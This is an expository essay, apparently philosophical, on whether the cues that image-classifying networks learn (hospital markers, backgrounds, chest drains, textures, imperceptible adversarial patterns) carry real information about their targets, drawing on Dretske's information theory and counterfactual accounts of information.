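A pneumonia study gives a clearer example of a collection artefact because the researchers could vary the correlation. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana.

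Researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But it was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, so much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

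A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its relevance maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most other regions of an image were also enough to identify the hospital. These maps don't show which signs the pneumonia network used, although Bell and Wang describe that network as having learned to detect the token.

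Zech and colleagues provided better evidence about the pneumonia network in another experiment, for which they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Share with pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Share with pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
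|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal shares, knowing the hospital did not help, and the network did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the shares differed, it did better at the training hospitals and apparently worse at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is clear in every unequal set.

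Zech and colleagues give two reasons why pneumonia appeared more common at Mount Sinai than at Indiana in the original data. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana ones came from outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. So Mount Sinai patients probably had more pneumonia, and looser labelling exaggerated the difference.

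Whether this correlation is accidental depends on which new cases we consider. Mount Sinai has stable equipment and a stable kind of patient, so new X-rays from the same two hospitals will show the same pattern. That meets Dretske's persistence condition. But having sicker patients gives a hospital no reason to use a particular style of token. Two hospitals are also a very small sample, so the match between how the X-rays look and how many patients are ill may be chance. The network's state can therefore depend on a cue that is useless at a third hospital and still carry some information about pneumonia at these two, at least in the weaker sense of changing the probability of pneumonia.

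The problem can arise even when a network is trained at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the inpatients had pneumonia compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients.

### Animals and their surroundings

Some correlations would exist even if nobody collected any data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses what to include. Each place has its own mix of species, so a particular bush or rock can indicate a particular animal.

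Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras. They tested it on pictures taken by the same ten cameras on other days and on pictures from nine new cameras.

| Pictures | Error at cameras from training | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

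The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. An animal is linked to a particular background because it lives near that camera. The link no longer holds at the next camera, and it may not last at the same one. Beery and colleagues alternated training days with test days because splitting the data at a single date brought in seasonal changes in the vegetation and the animals.

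The study shows that recognition got worse in new places, but it is less clear that backgrounds were the reason. Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error at new cameras was still 2.4 times as high as at familiar ones. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between places. To test whether a network uses the background, researchers have to change the background while keeping the animal the same.

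Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much networks depend on a background that suits the object. They sorted pictures from ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and insect, then cut out the main object and pasted it onto a background from another picture of the same class or of a randomly chosen class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures this dependence. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes.

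Networks trained on backgrounds with the object removed reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the rectangles that Xiao and colleagues used to cover the objects, because the size of each rectangle revealed the size of the object. A network trained only on objects still scored about 23% on these pictures.

They also found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background could make the network give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most misleading background. When they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points, but it did worse on the original photographs, where the background had been helping.

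Xiao and colleagues didn't investigate why the backgrounds went with the objects. Part of the reason must be that fish live in water and insects visit flowers, but how people take photographs matters too. Bell and Wang reproduce an ImageNet picture of a person posing with their catch, a freshwater fish called a tench. A network could learn from such pictures to associate tench with anglers. That association would fail for a tench in a pond, whereas an association between fish and water would fail for a fish on a kitchen table.

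### Backgrounds and current vision models

Vision models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, by pasting objects onto backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They used ten image classifiers to rank the backgrounds by how closely each one's original object resembled the new one. Every model's accuracy fell as the resemblance decreased, with a drop of about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least similar pairs.

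As the mismatch grew, accuracy mostly fell for natural scenes but rose for some scenes with human surroundings. The decline also depended on ranking the pairs by visual resemblance. When Bersch and colleagues ranked them by a dictionary-like classification of meanings instead, the curve had a different shape.

When shown only the background, six representative models correctly named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, choosing from a thousand classes. This figure may be a little high because Bersch and colleagues filled the holes with an image-generating network, though under human supervision. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such networks because one might, for example, have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

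How much a model depends on a cue varies with how researchers build and train it, even when the correlation in the data is the same. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, trained models on the same images and captions with three different objectives, and the model trained with their own objective was less sensitive to backgrounds than those trained with the CLIP and SigLIP objectives. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a gap of only 2.4 points between same-class and random backgrounds for a model that finds the object and masks the rest of the picture. It also found that DINOv2, a model with more advanced pre-training, did worse on this measure than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 misleading patterns from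 real images, and even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns.

### Chest drains as an effect of the disease

Sometimes the target causes the cue, as when an animal's fur gives its picture a certain texture. A medical example is pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a network trained to detect pneumothorax may learn to detect the drain.

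*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most of the pneumothorax X-rays it examined contained a drain, and that performance was far worse on those without one. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because the others are already being treated. The drain is there because of the disease, so the paper's statement that it is "not causally linked to pneumothorax diagnosis" is true only if it means that a drain is not part of the disease.

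Two later papers give further evidence that drains affect the answers. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a classifier's performance at detecting pneumothorax differed significantly between men and women when the test set had its natural distribution of drains, but not when drains were equally common in both sexes. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) attached small classifiers to successive stages of MedCLIP, a model for medical images. Some X-rays show a drain but no pneumothorax, and the classifiers at the later stages were more confident that the disease was present in these than in X-rays with neither.

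The link between pneumothorax and drains holds wherever doctors use drains to treat it. Zech and colleagues say that models which exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still be of little clinical use. A network that relied on drains might pass a test at a new hospital and then fail in an emergency department, where patients have their X-rays before anyone inserts a drain.

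In the emergency department, a drain would still be good evidence of pneumothorax, but hardly anyone there has one yet, so its absence no longer suggests that the lung is healthy. The network's negative answers have therefore lost most of their information about the disease, though its positive answers may still carry information, at least in a sense that allows for some exceptions.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

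Machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious" for all four kinds of correlation. Bell and Wang apply it to the chance link between the moon and air pollution, and *Navigating Shortcuts* applies it to both the photographer's signature and the waterbirds' background. *Hidden Stratification* calls chest drains "spurious correlates", although the disease leads to the drain. So we can't tell from the word alone whether a network's state tracks an accident.

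In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that comes either from coincidence or from a third factor that affects both variables. This doesn't match the philosophers' distinction. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, since lighting up the night would not change the tides, but it is stable and could help someone predict them. It therefore meets Dretske's persistence condition, unlike the correlation between the moon and air pollution.

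Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the statistical definition. Instead, they call a correlation spurious for one or more of four reasons:

- It is irrelevant to the task.
- It doesn't generalise to new data.
- A person wouldn't use it.
- Using it causes harm.

Relevance depends on what the researcher wants. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of classifying birds by habitat. For that task, the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious, although the correlation between them is unchanged. Dretske's condition gives the same result for both tasks, because it depends only on what keeps the bird and the background together.

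Whether people would use a cue doesn't settle whether it accompanies the target by coincidence either. People use backgrounds too, as Xiao and colleagues note, especially when an object is blurred. And a person might overlook a faint pattern in an X-ray that a disease reliably produces. A correlation can also be harmful to use without being a coincidence. Bell and Wang give the example of programs that detect abusive messages. Abuse is often aimed at minority groups, so naming such a group is stably correlated with abuse. A program that relies on this correlation will also flag innocent messages from or about members of the group.

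Generalisation comes closest, because a correlation that nothing sustains will usually fail in new data. But a correlation with a good explanation can fail there too, as in the emergency department, and a coincidence can continue for a while by luck. Researchers who use this sense ask whether the correlation holds in other data, while Dretske asks what makes it hold. They also have to specify which other data count. Bell and Wang observe that if a correlation had to hold under every possible distribution of data, all correlations would be spurious, because some distribution breaks each one. Dretske's channel conditions deal with the same difficulty for instruments.

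### Why a causal explanation doesn't guarantee new cases

A correlation can fail to extend to new cases even when the target causes the cue. Pneumothorax leads to a chest drain only after a doctor inserts one, which takes time, so the correlation is missing in patients who don't have a drain yet. A correlation can also persist when neither variable affects the other. The tides and the brightness of the night will stay correlated for as long as the moon governs both.

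An explanation is still useful because it identifies the conditions that a new case must share with the old ones. These are the two hospitals' equipment and patients for the pneumonia network, and the place and perhaps the season for the camera traps. For the drains, the condition is that treatment has begun, and moving to another hospital may make no difference. Two datasets can therefore differ in the relevant condition even if they look very similar.

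Sometimes the conditions change gradually. Stich discusses Dretske's example of birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't store the same noxious substance. Where there are no viceroys, a state in the bird's brain can indicate a monarch. Where viceroys are common and the bird can't tell the two apart, that state indicates only that one or the other is present. Stich imagines a region with many viceroys at one end, none at the other and a steady decline in between. He finds no principled point at which the state begins to indicate monarchs alone. A hospital that takes some X-rays before inserting a drain and some afterwards raises the same problem. Even if we know exactly why drains accompany the disease, we still have to decide which patients to count.

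## Texture and imperceptible patterns with a lawful basis

Elephants have wrinkled grey skin because of the way they grow, so elephants in new photographs will have it too. A network that recognised elephants by their skin might therefore carry lawful information about them, even though people mostly go by the outline. Recognising elephants by their skin could still count as a shortcut, because it fails on a silhouette or a line drawing.

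### Pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with four convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over a picture. The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant and bottle. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 new pictures. Nearly all of these combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. For example, a standard network called ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence.

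The usual score for such a test is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape, and N_texture is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. If a network gave 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 others, its shape bias would be 200/800, or 25%.

The shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. In a separate experiment, people told to ignore shape and go by texture still gave many shape answers.

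But people also recognised almost all of the pictures that contained only texture. They can identify an elephant from a patch of its skin. The experiment therefore shows that people nearly always go by shape when shape and texture disagree, not that texture is useless to them.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its top five predictions included the right category for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, while the standard network's did so for only 16.4% of the stylised ones. So the design of ResNet-50 does not force it to rely on texture.

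Texture is very informative in ordinary photographs, however. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The figure fell to 10.0% when the researchers trained and tested it on stylised pictures.

### What a texture carries information about

The conflict pictures show which cue a network uses, but not why that cue accompanies the target. Cats with elephant skin don't occur outside the laboratory, so the network's mistake on that picture is compatible with a lawful link between elephants and their skin everywhere else.

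If tree bark produced the same state as elephant skin, the state wouldn't carry the information that an elephant was present. Shape has the same problem, because toys and statues can have an elephant's shape. In a toy shop, skin would be a better guide than shape to whether a real elephant was there.

Some textures in the experiment have a different basis from elephant skin. A single bottle has no distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side as the "bottle texture". This texture goes with bottles because it is made of bottles, including their outlines. The overall score combines cases like this with skin and fur, so we can't use it to judge whether the textures a network follows are lawful signs of their categories.

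### Removing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict pictures on three grounds:

- The textures also contain colours and pieces of outline.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from all over the picture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

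They therefore weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted the shapes of parts, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written names.

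The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
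| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and nearly three-quarters when the images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so texture alone was evidently not enough to maintain accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts, and that better training can reduce this reliance.

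The two losses are hard to compare because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A stronger filter might have caused a larger loss, but it would also have blurred the shapes. Shuffling also creates new straight edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations reduce a feature without eliminating it and may add artefacts.

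### How the two designs can disagree

A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict, and still classify pictures well when texture is removed. Suppose a network adds up points for each label, and in an ordinary picture of a cat the fur gives "cat" 3 points and the shape gives it 2. In a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins 3 to 2. If we smooth away the fur in the ordinary picture, "cat" still wins 2 to 0. The conflict test measures which cue is stronger, so we need the removal test to find out whether the remaining cues are enough.

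This example doesn't explain why shuffling did so much damage. Part of the reason may be that the two papers define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues contrast texture with the shape of the whole object, and they count a region as texture if its statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes. Burgert and colleagues count small contours as shape. A network that relied on ears, eyes and edges of fur could therefore look biased towards texture in the first study and reliant on local shape in the second. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples of conflict pictures in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines, which supports this explanation.

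Which description is right matters little for the question of lawfulness, because the contour of an elephant's ear and the wrinkles on its skin both result from the animal's biology.

How much a network relies on texture also depends on what it has to recognise. Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied unusually heavily on texture for some ImageNet categories, including alligators. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures relied on texture more than those trained on everyday photographs or medical images. The researchers suggest this is because many of the categories, such as fields and residential areas, consist of texture-like patterns. A field has no characteristic outline, so it would be odd to call its texture a shortcut.

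More recent models vary in how much they rely on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision models still mostly follow texture in conflict pictures, while models trained with language guidance rely much more on shape. This fits the result for CLIP, which learned from captions and came closest to people in the removal tests. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shift towards shape after training modelled on the development of human sight. It uses the same shape-bias score as the original experiment, so the objections to conflict pictures apply to it too.

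### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gives a wrong answer. People can see texture, but these alterations are usually too slight for them to notice. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) reproduces a famous case in which a network recognises a panda but answers "gibbon" after someone adds faint noise to the picture.

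One explanation is that the network has picked up coincidences in its training pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that many of these errors come from patterns that really do predict the category. They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

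E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.2, but an invisible change can always lower y · f(x) by 0.5. The second average is then −0.3. The feature is useful for ordinary pictures but not robust, because it misleads the network when someone tampers with them.

To test whether networks use such features, the researchers built a training set in which only the invisible patterns matched the labels:

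1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.
2. They took a picture, such as one of a dog, and chose a category at random, such as "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly until the network answered "cat".
4. They labelled the picture "cat", although people would still see a dog.
5. They trained a new network on these relabelled pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

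In a second version, the new categories followed a fixed rule. For example, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from the visible features would classify ordinary dogs as cats and fail the test.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
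| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The new networks did far better, although nearly every label they learned from would look wrong to a person.

### Why the patterns are not accidents of the training sample

The test pictures were not used to make the altered ones, so chance agreement in the training sample can't explain the results. If the patterns had matched the categories only by luck, the new networks would have classified about 10% of the test pictures correctly.

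Other networks can also learn from the patterns that the first network uses. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on pictures they had altered using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, as we would expect if different networks tend to pick up the same patterns.

In the random version, the alterations could also slightly change visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule gives stronger evidence because the visible features there point to the wrong answers.

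But the experiment doesn't show why the patterns accompany the categories. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so a trace of how people gathered or processed them would help a network classify both. Similarly, the pneumonia network's cues worked on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. The patterns could be an artefact of the collection, a local regularity or an effect of the animal itself.

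*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) favours the last of these for many patterns. It hypothesises that networks often respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and that an adversary can exploit this. Such a pattern would have the same kind of lawful basis as elephant skin.

Other adversarial examples may have no such basis. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some don't use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. So we can't infer from the experiment that a given adversarial example contains a real sign of the category it triggers.

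*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard for real features. It argues that if the invisible patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. But a pattern can be a poor basis for learning and still depend lawfully on the target, just as a barometer reading depends on air pressure but is little use for measuring most other things.

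An accuracy of 43.7% is far below the probability of 1 that Dretske requires for a signal to carry information. On a weaker theory such as Scarantino's, the patterns can carry information because they make some categories more probable than others.

### Artefacts of processing

The patterns might also depend on how networks process pictures. Boge discusses a 2020 distinction by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who divides predictive patterns that people can't make sense of into artefacts and patterns inherent in the data that only non-human processing can detect.

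An artefact in this sense is a regular pattern that comes from an interaction between an instrument and the world. It differs from random noise, which doesn't repeat, and from the collection artefacts discussed earlier. The Doppler effect is an everyday example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener who didn't know about the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed. But the size of the shift depends on the train's speed, and weather radar uses the same effect to measure how fast rain is moving.

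Another example is approximating a signal with a sum of smooth waves. If the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot therefore reliably shows where the jump is, but it misleads anyone who takes it for the signal's height.

The Doppler shift and the overshoot are artefacts in this sense, but they aren't accidental. They follow from physics and mathematics, and they would occur in new cases. They therefore carry nomic information, though perhaps not the information a naive observer takes from them. If a network's invisible patterns are artefacts of this kind, we should ask what in the picture causes them and whether that cause accompanies the target for a stable reason.

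If a pattern appeared in only one network design, we would suspect that the design produced it. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, five designs succeeded, which is evidence that the patterns aren't an artefact of ResNet-50 alone. They could still be an artefact that all five designs share, because the designs may process pictures in similar ways.

### Real properties without a human concept

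Boge considers a hypothetical network that succeeds by tracking a real property for which nobody has a concept. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". Unlike the cue in an ordinary Clever Hans case, this property remains predictive on new data, but people cannot understand why the network succeeds.

He attributes "functional concept proxies" to networks rather than concepts. These proxies are structures that function as concepts in some tasks and fail in others. Carrying information doesn't require having concepts, since a fuel gauge carries information about petrol without having any concept of it.

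His main evidence comes from physics. In one study he describes, researchers trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated data. Physicists can calculate the mass of such a particle from the energies and momenta of the particles it decays into. The researchers reweighted the data so that all masses were equally common, which removed mass as a clue but changed other quantities much less. The network's performance then fell to chance. In a variant of the simulation, it fell to chance only after they also removed a clue about the angles at which electrons and positrons scatter. The network had apparently derived information about these quantities from simpler measurements.

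Mass depends on those measurements through the conservation of energy and momentum, so this is a clear case of lawful dependence. The data were simulated, however, so the network's success carries over to a real collider only if the simulation is accurate. Boge points out that simulations can also introduce misleading correlations, for instance with the masses the programmers assumed.

Another network, SciNet, learned to predict the motion of a damped pendulum while passing its information through three internal units. One unit followed the damping, another followed the spring constant in the equation of motion, and the third hardly varied. Nobody had told the network about either quantity. The researchers could recognise what the units tracked because they already knew which quantities to compare them with. If a unit tracked a property that nobody had thought of, they wouldn't know what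 to compare it with.

These studies show that networks can find lawful quantities without anyone naming them, but none involves a quantity that was new to science. Boge thinks cases with new quantities are likely but not inevitable, so the problem he describes is partly a prediction.

### Why non-human cues need not be accidental

People don't use every cue that lawfully accompanies a target, and some of these cues they can't perceive. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour-detecting cell and can see differences in plumage that people can't, yet those differences still depend on the feathers. Nobody can see the mass of a short-lived particle either. So when a network responds to a cue that people don't use, it doesn't follow that the cue is an accident of the data.

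Human perception has no special place in Dretske's definition. Different receivers may pick up different signals, but a signal depends on the same things whether or not people can detect it.

The two distinctions therefore cut across each other:

| | Something sustains the link to the target | The link is a coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can use the cue | An elephant's outline | The phase of the moon as a sign of air pollution in one sample |
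| People can't use the cue unaided | A particle's mass, worked out from its decay products | A faint acoustic measurement that separates fifteen speakers by luck |

The invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 belong in the second row. The experiment shows that they aren't coincidences of the training sample, but it doesn't show what makes them persist.

Natural selection shaped human perception to pick out things that mattered to our ancestors, so the features we notice have a record of reliability that a newly found pixel pattern lacks. We can also look at a watermark and guess where it came from, which we can't do with an imperceptible pattern. These are reasons to investigate an unfamiliar cue more carefully, for example by testing it on pictures from an unrelated collection, but they don't show that the cue is accidental.

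A prankster can make a sound instrument give a false reading, but Dretske doesn't conclude that the instrument carries no information when nobody interferes. The same reasoning applies to the invisible pattern, though critics might object that an adversary can easily change it while leaving the dog in the picture untouched. Much depends on whether interference is a real possibility. Hardly anyone has a reason to tamper with holiday photographs of dogs, but a thief has a strong reason to tamper with the images a face-recognition lock receives. For the lock, an easily altered pattern is more like the doorbell that children keep pressing, which doesn't reliably indicate that a visitor is at the door.

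## Asking what the network would have done without the target

A thief might fool a lock, and children might press a doorbell, so we can ask what the signal would have been if the target had been absent. Dretske treated the answer as a symptom of an underlying law. In 2006 the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin used it to define information.

### The counterfactual theory of information

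The Informational Turn's *Problems with An Objective Counterfactual Theory of Information*, a critical blog post, reproduces their definition. A signal x, by being F, carries information about y's being G exactly when the following conditional is non-vacuously true:

if y were not G, then x would not have been F.

The word "non-vacuously" excludes conditionals that are true only because their first half is impossible. Seven is necessarily prime, so on the standard account "if seven were not prime, this thermometer would not read 72°F" is true. Without this restriction, the thermometer would carry the information that seven is prime. Both states must also be actual, so information is always true, as on Dretske's theory.

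The definition doesn't require a probability of 1. If a horse is present in only 95 of every 100 pictures that a network labels "horse", Cohen and Meskin would apply the definition to each picture separately. In any of the 95, the output carries the information that a horse is present if the network would have answered differently without that horse. They count this tolerance of error as an advantage.

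The definition doesn't mention laws either, though a law may explain why the conditional is true. *A Modest Proposal* distinguishes two senses in which laws "support" counterfactuals. In the first, people who accept a law generally accept the counterfactuals that go with it, while in the second, the law is part of nature and makes the counterfactuals true. Someone who accepts the second sense can say that optics and the network's weights make Cohen and Meskin's conditional true, without putting laws into the definition. Some philosophers would rather keep laws in the definition, including Baker (2021), who defends a view of information as both lawful and always true in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*.

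Cohen and Meskin also drop k, the receiver's prior knowledge. They want information to be an objective relation that could help explain knowledge, and a definition that mentioned knowledge would make that explanation circular.

### One horse picture and three suppositions

For a tagged horse photograph that the Fisher vector classifier labelled correctly, we can ask whether the classifier would still have answered "horse" if the photograph had not shown one. On David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, we look at the possible cases where the photograph shows no horse and pick those most similar to the actual case. Several cases could qualify as the most similar.

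If someone erased the horse and left the tag, the classifier would probably still answer "horse", as it did when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a sports car. The conditional is then false, and the output carries no information about the horse, though it does carry information about the tag, because deleting the tag removed the answer.

If the photographer had pointed the camera at a dog instead, and the picture collection had published the photograph with its usual tag, the classifier would again have answered "horse", so the conditional is again false. But this result depends on how the collection operates. If a dog picture would have gone to another website and received no tag, the classifier would probably not have answered "horse", and the conditional would be true.

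This second supposition involves reasoning backwards from what the picture shows to what the photographer did earlier. Philosophers call this backtracking, and they disagree about when to allow it. Dantas proposes that it is reasonable when the supposed state transmits less information about the past event than the actual state does. The absence of a horse in the picture is much weaker evidence of where the photographer pointed the camera than the presence of one, so his proposal seems to permit backtracking here.

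Finally, suppose that this photographer photographs only horses. Without a horse, there would have been no picture, and the classifier would have had no input. The conditional is therefore true, so the output carries information about the horse after all, even though the picture and the weights are the same as before.

That last result is suspicious, because a broken classifier that answered "horse" to every picture would pass the same test. We could require that the classifier receive a picture, but then we have to say which one, which returns us to the first two suppositions. Dretske's definition avoids the problem. If we hold fixed that the photographer takes only pictures of horses, it was already certain that the picture would show one, so the output adds no information. Cohen and Meskin's exclusion does not apply here, because it covers only what could not have been otherwise, and this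 photographer could have photographed people instead.

### An experiment for each supposition

Each supposition corresponds to a different experiment. The table adds the supposition that the tag was missing, since researchers often test that one first.

| Supposition | Experiment | Result for the tagged picture |
|---|---|---|
| The tag had been missing | Delete the cue | The answer changes, so the output carries information about the tag |
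| The horse had been missing and the tag had stayed | Replace the target with grass or another object | The answer probably stays, so the output carries no information about the horse |
| The photographer had photographed something else | Collect new cases from the same source | The result depends on whether the source's other pictures have the tag |
| The photographer would have taken no picture | Check whether the source has any pictures without horses | There is nothing to run the classifier on |

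Deleting the cue tests only whether the network's state depends on the cue, because the horse is in the picture both before and after. Replacing the horse while keeping the cue tests whether the state depends on the horse. New pictures also test whether the cue and the horse occur together outside the original data, which editing the original pictures cannot show.

The choice matters for the pneumonia network. We could edit the signs of pneumonia out of a Mount Sinai X-ray, or we could collect X-rays of Mount Sinai patients who don't have pneumonia. Both leave the marks of the hospital in place. But if the patient had been healthy and had therefore never gone to hospital, there would be no X-ray, just as a photographer who takes pictures only of horses would have taken no picture if the horse hadn't been there.

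### When either of two cues would have been enough

Another photograph shows a horse in a stable yard. Suppose the horse and the yard each add 3 points to a classifier's score, and the classifier answers "horse" whenever the score is at least 2.

| Picture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Horse in the yard | 6 | "horse" |
| Yard without the horse | 3 | "horse" |
| Horse in front of a grey wall | 3 | "horse" |
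| Grey wall only | 0 | not "horse" |

When either of two components in a network is enough to produce an answer, removing just one leaves the answer unchanged. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and warns that researchers who test one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

In this example, removing the horse lowers the score from 6 to 3 without changing the answer, so measuring the score would reveal the horse's effect. But suppose that the part of the network that detects yards is active only when the part that detects horses is not. The score is then 3 with or without the horse, because the yard is a backup cause that takes over when the horse is missing. Only removing both would show that the answer depends on the two together.

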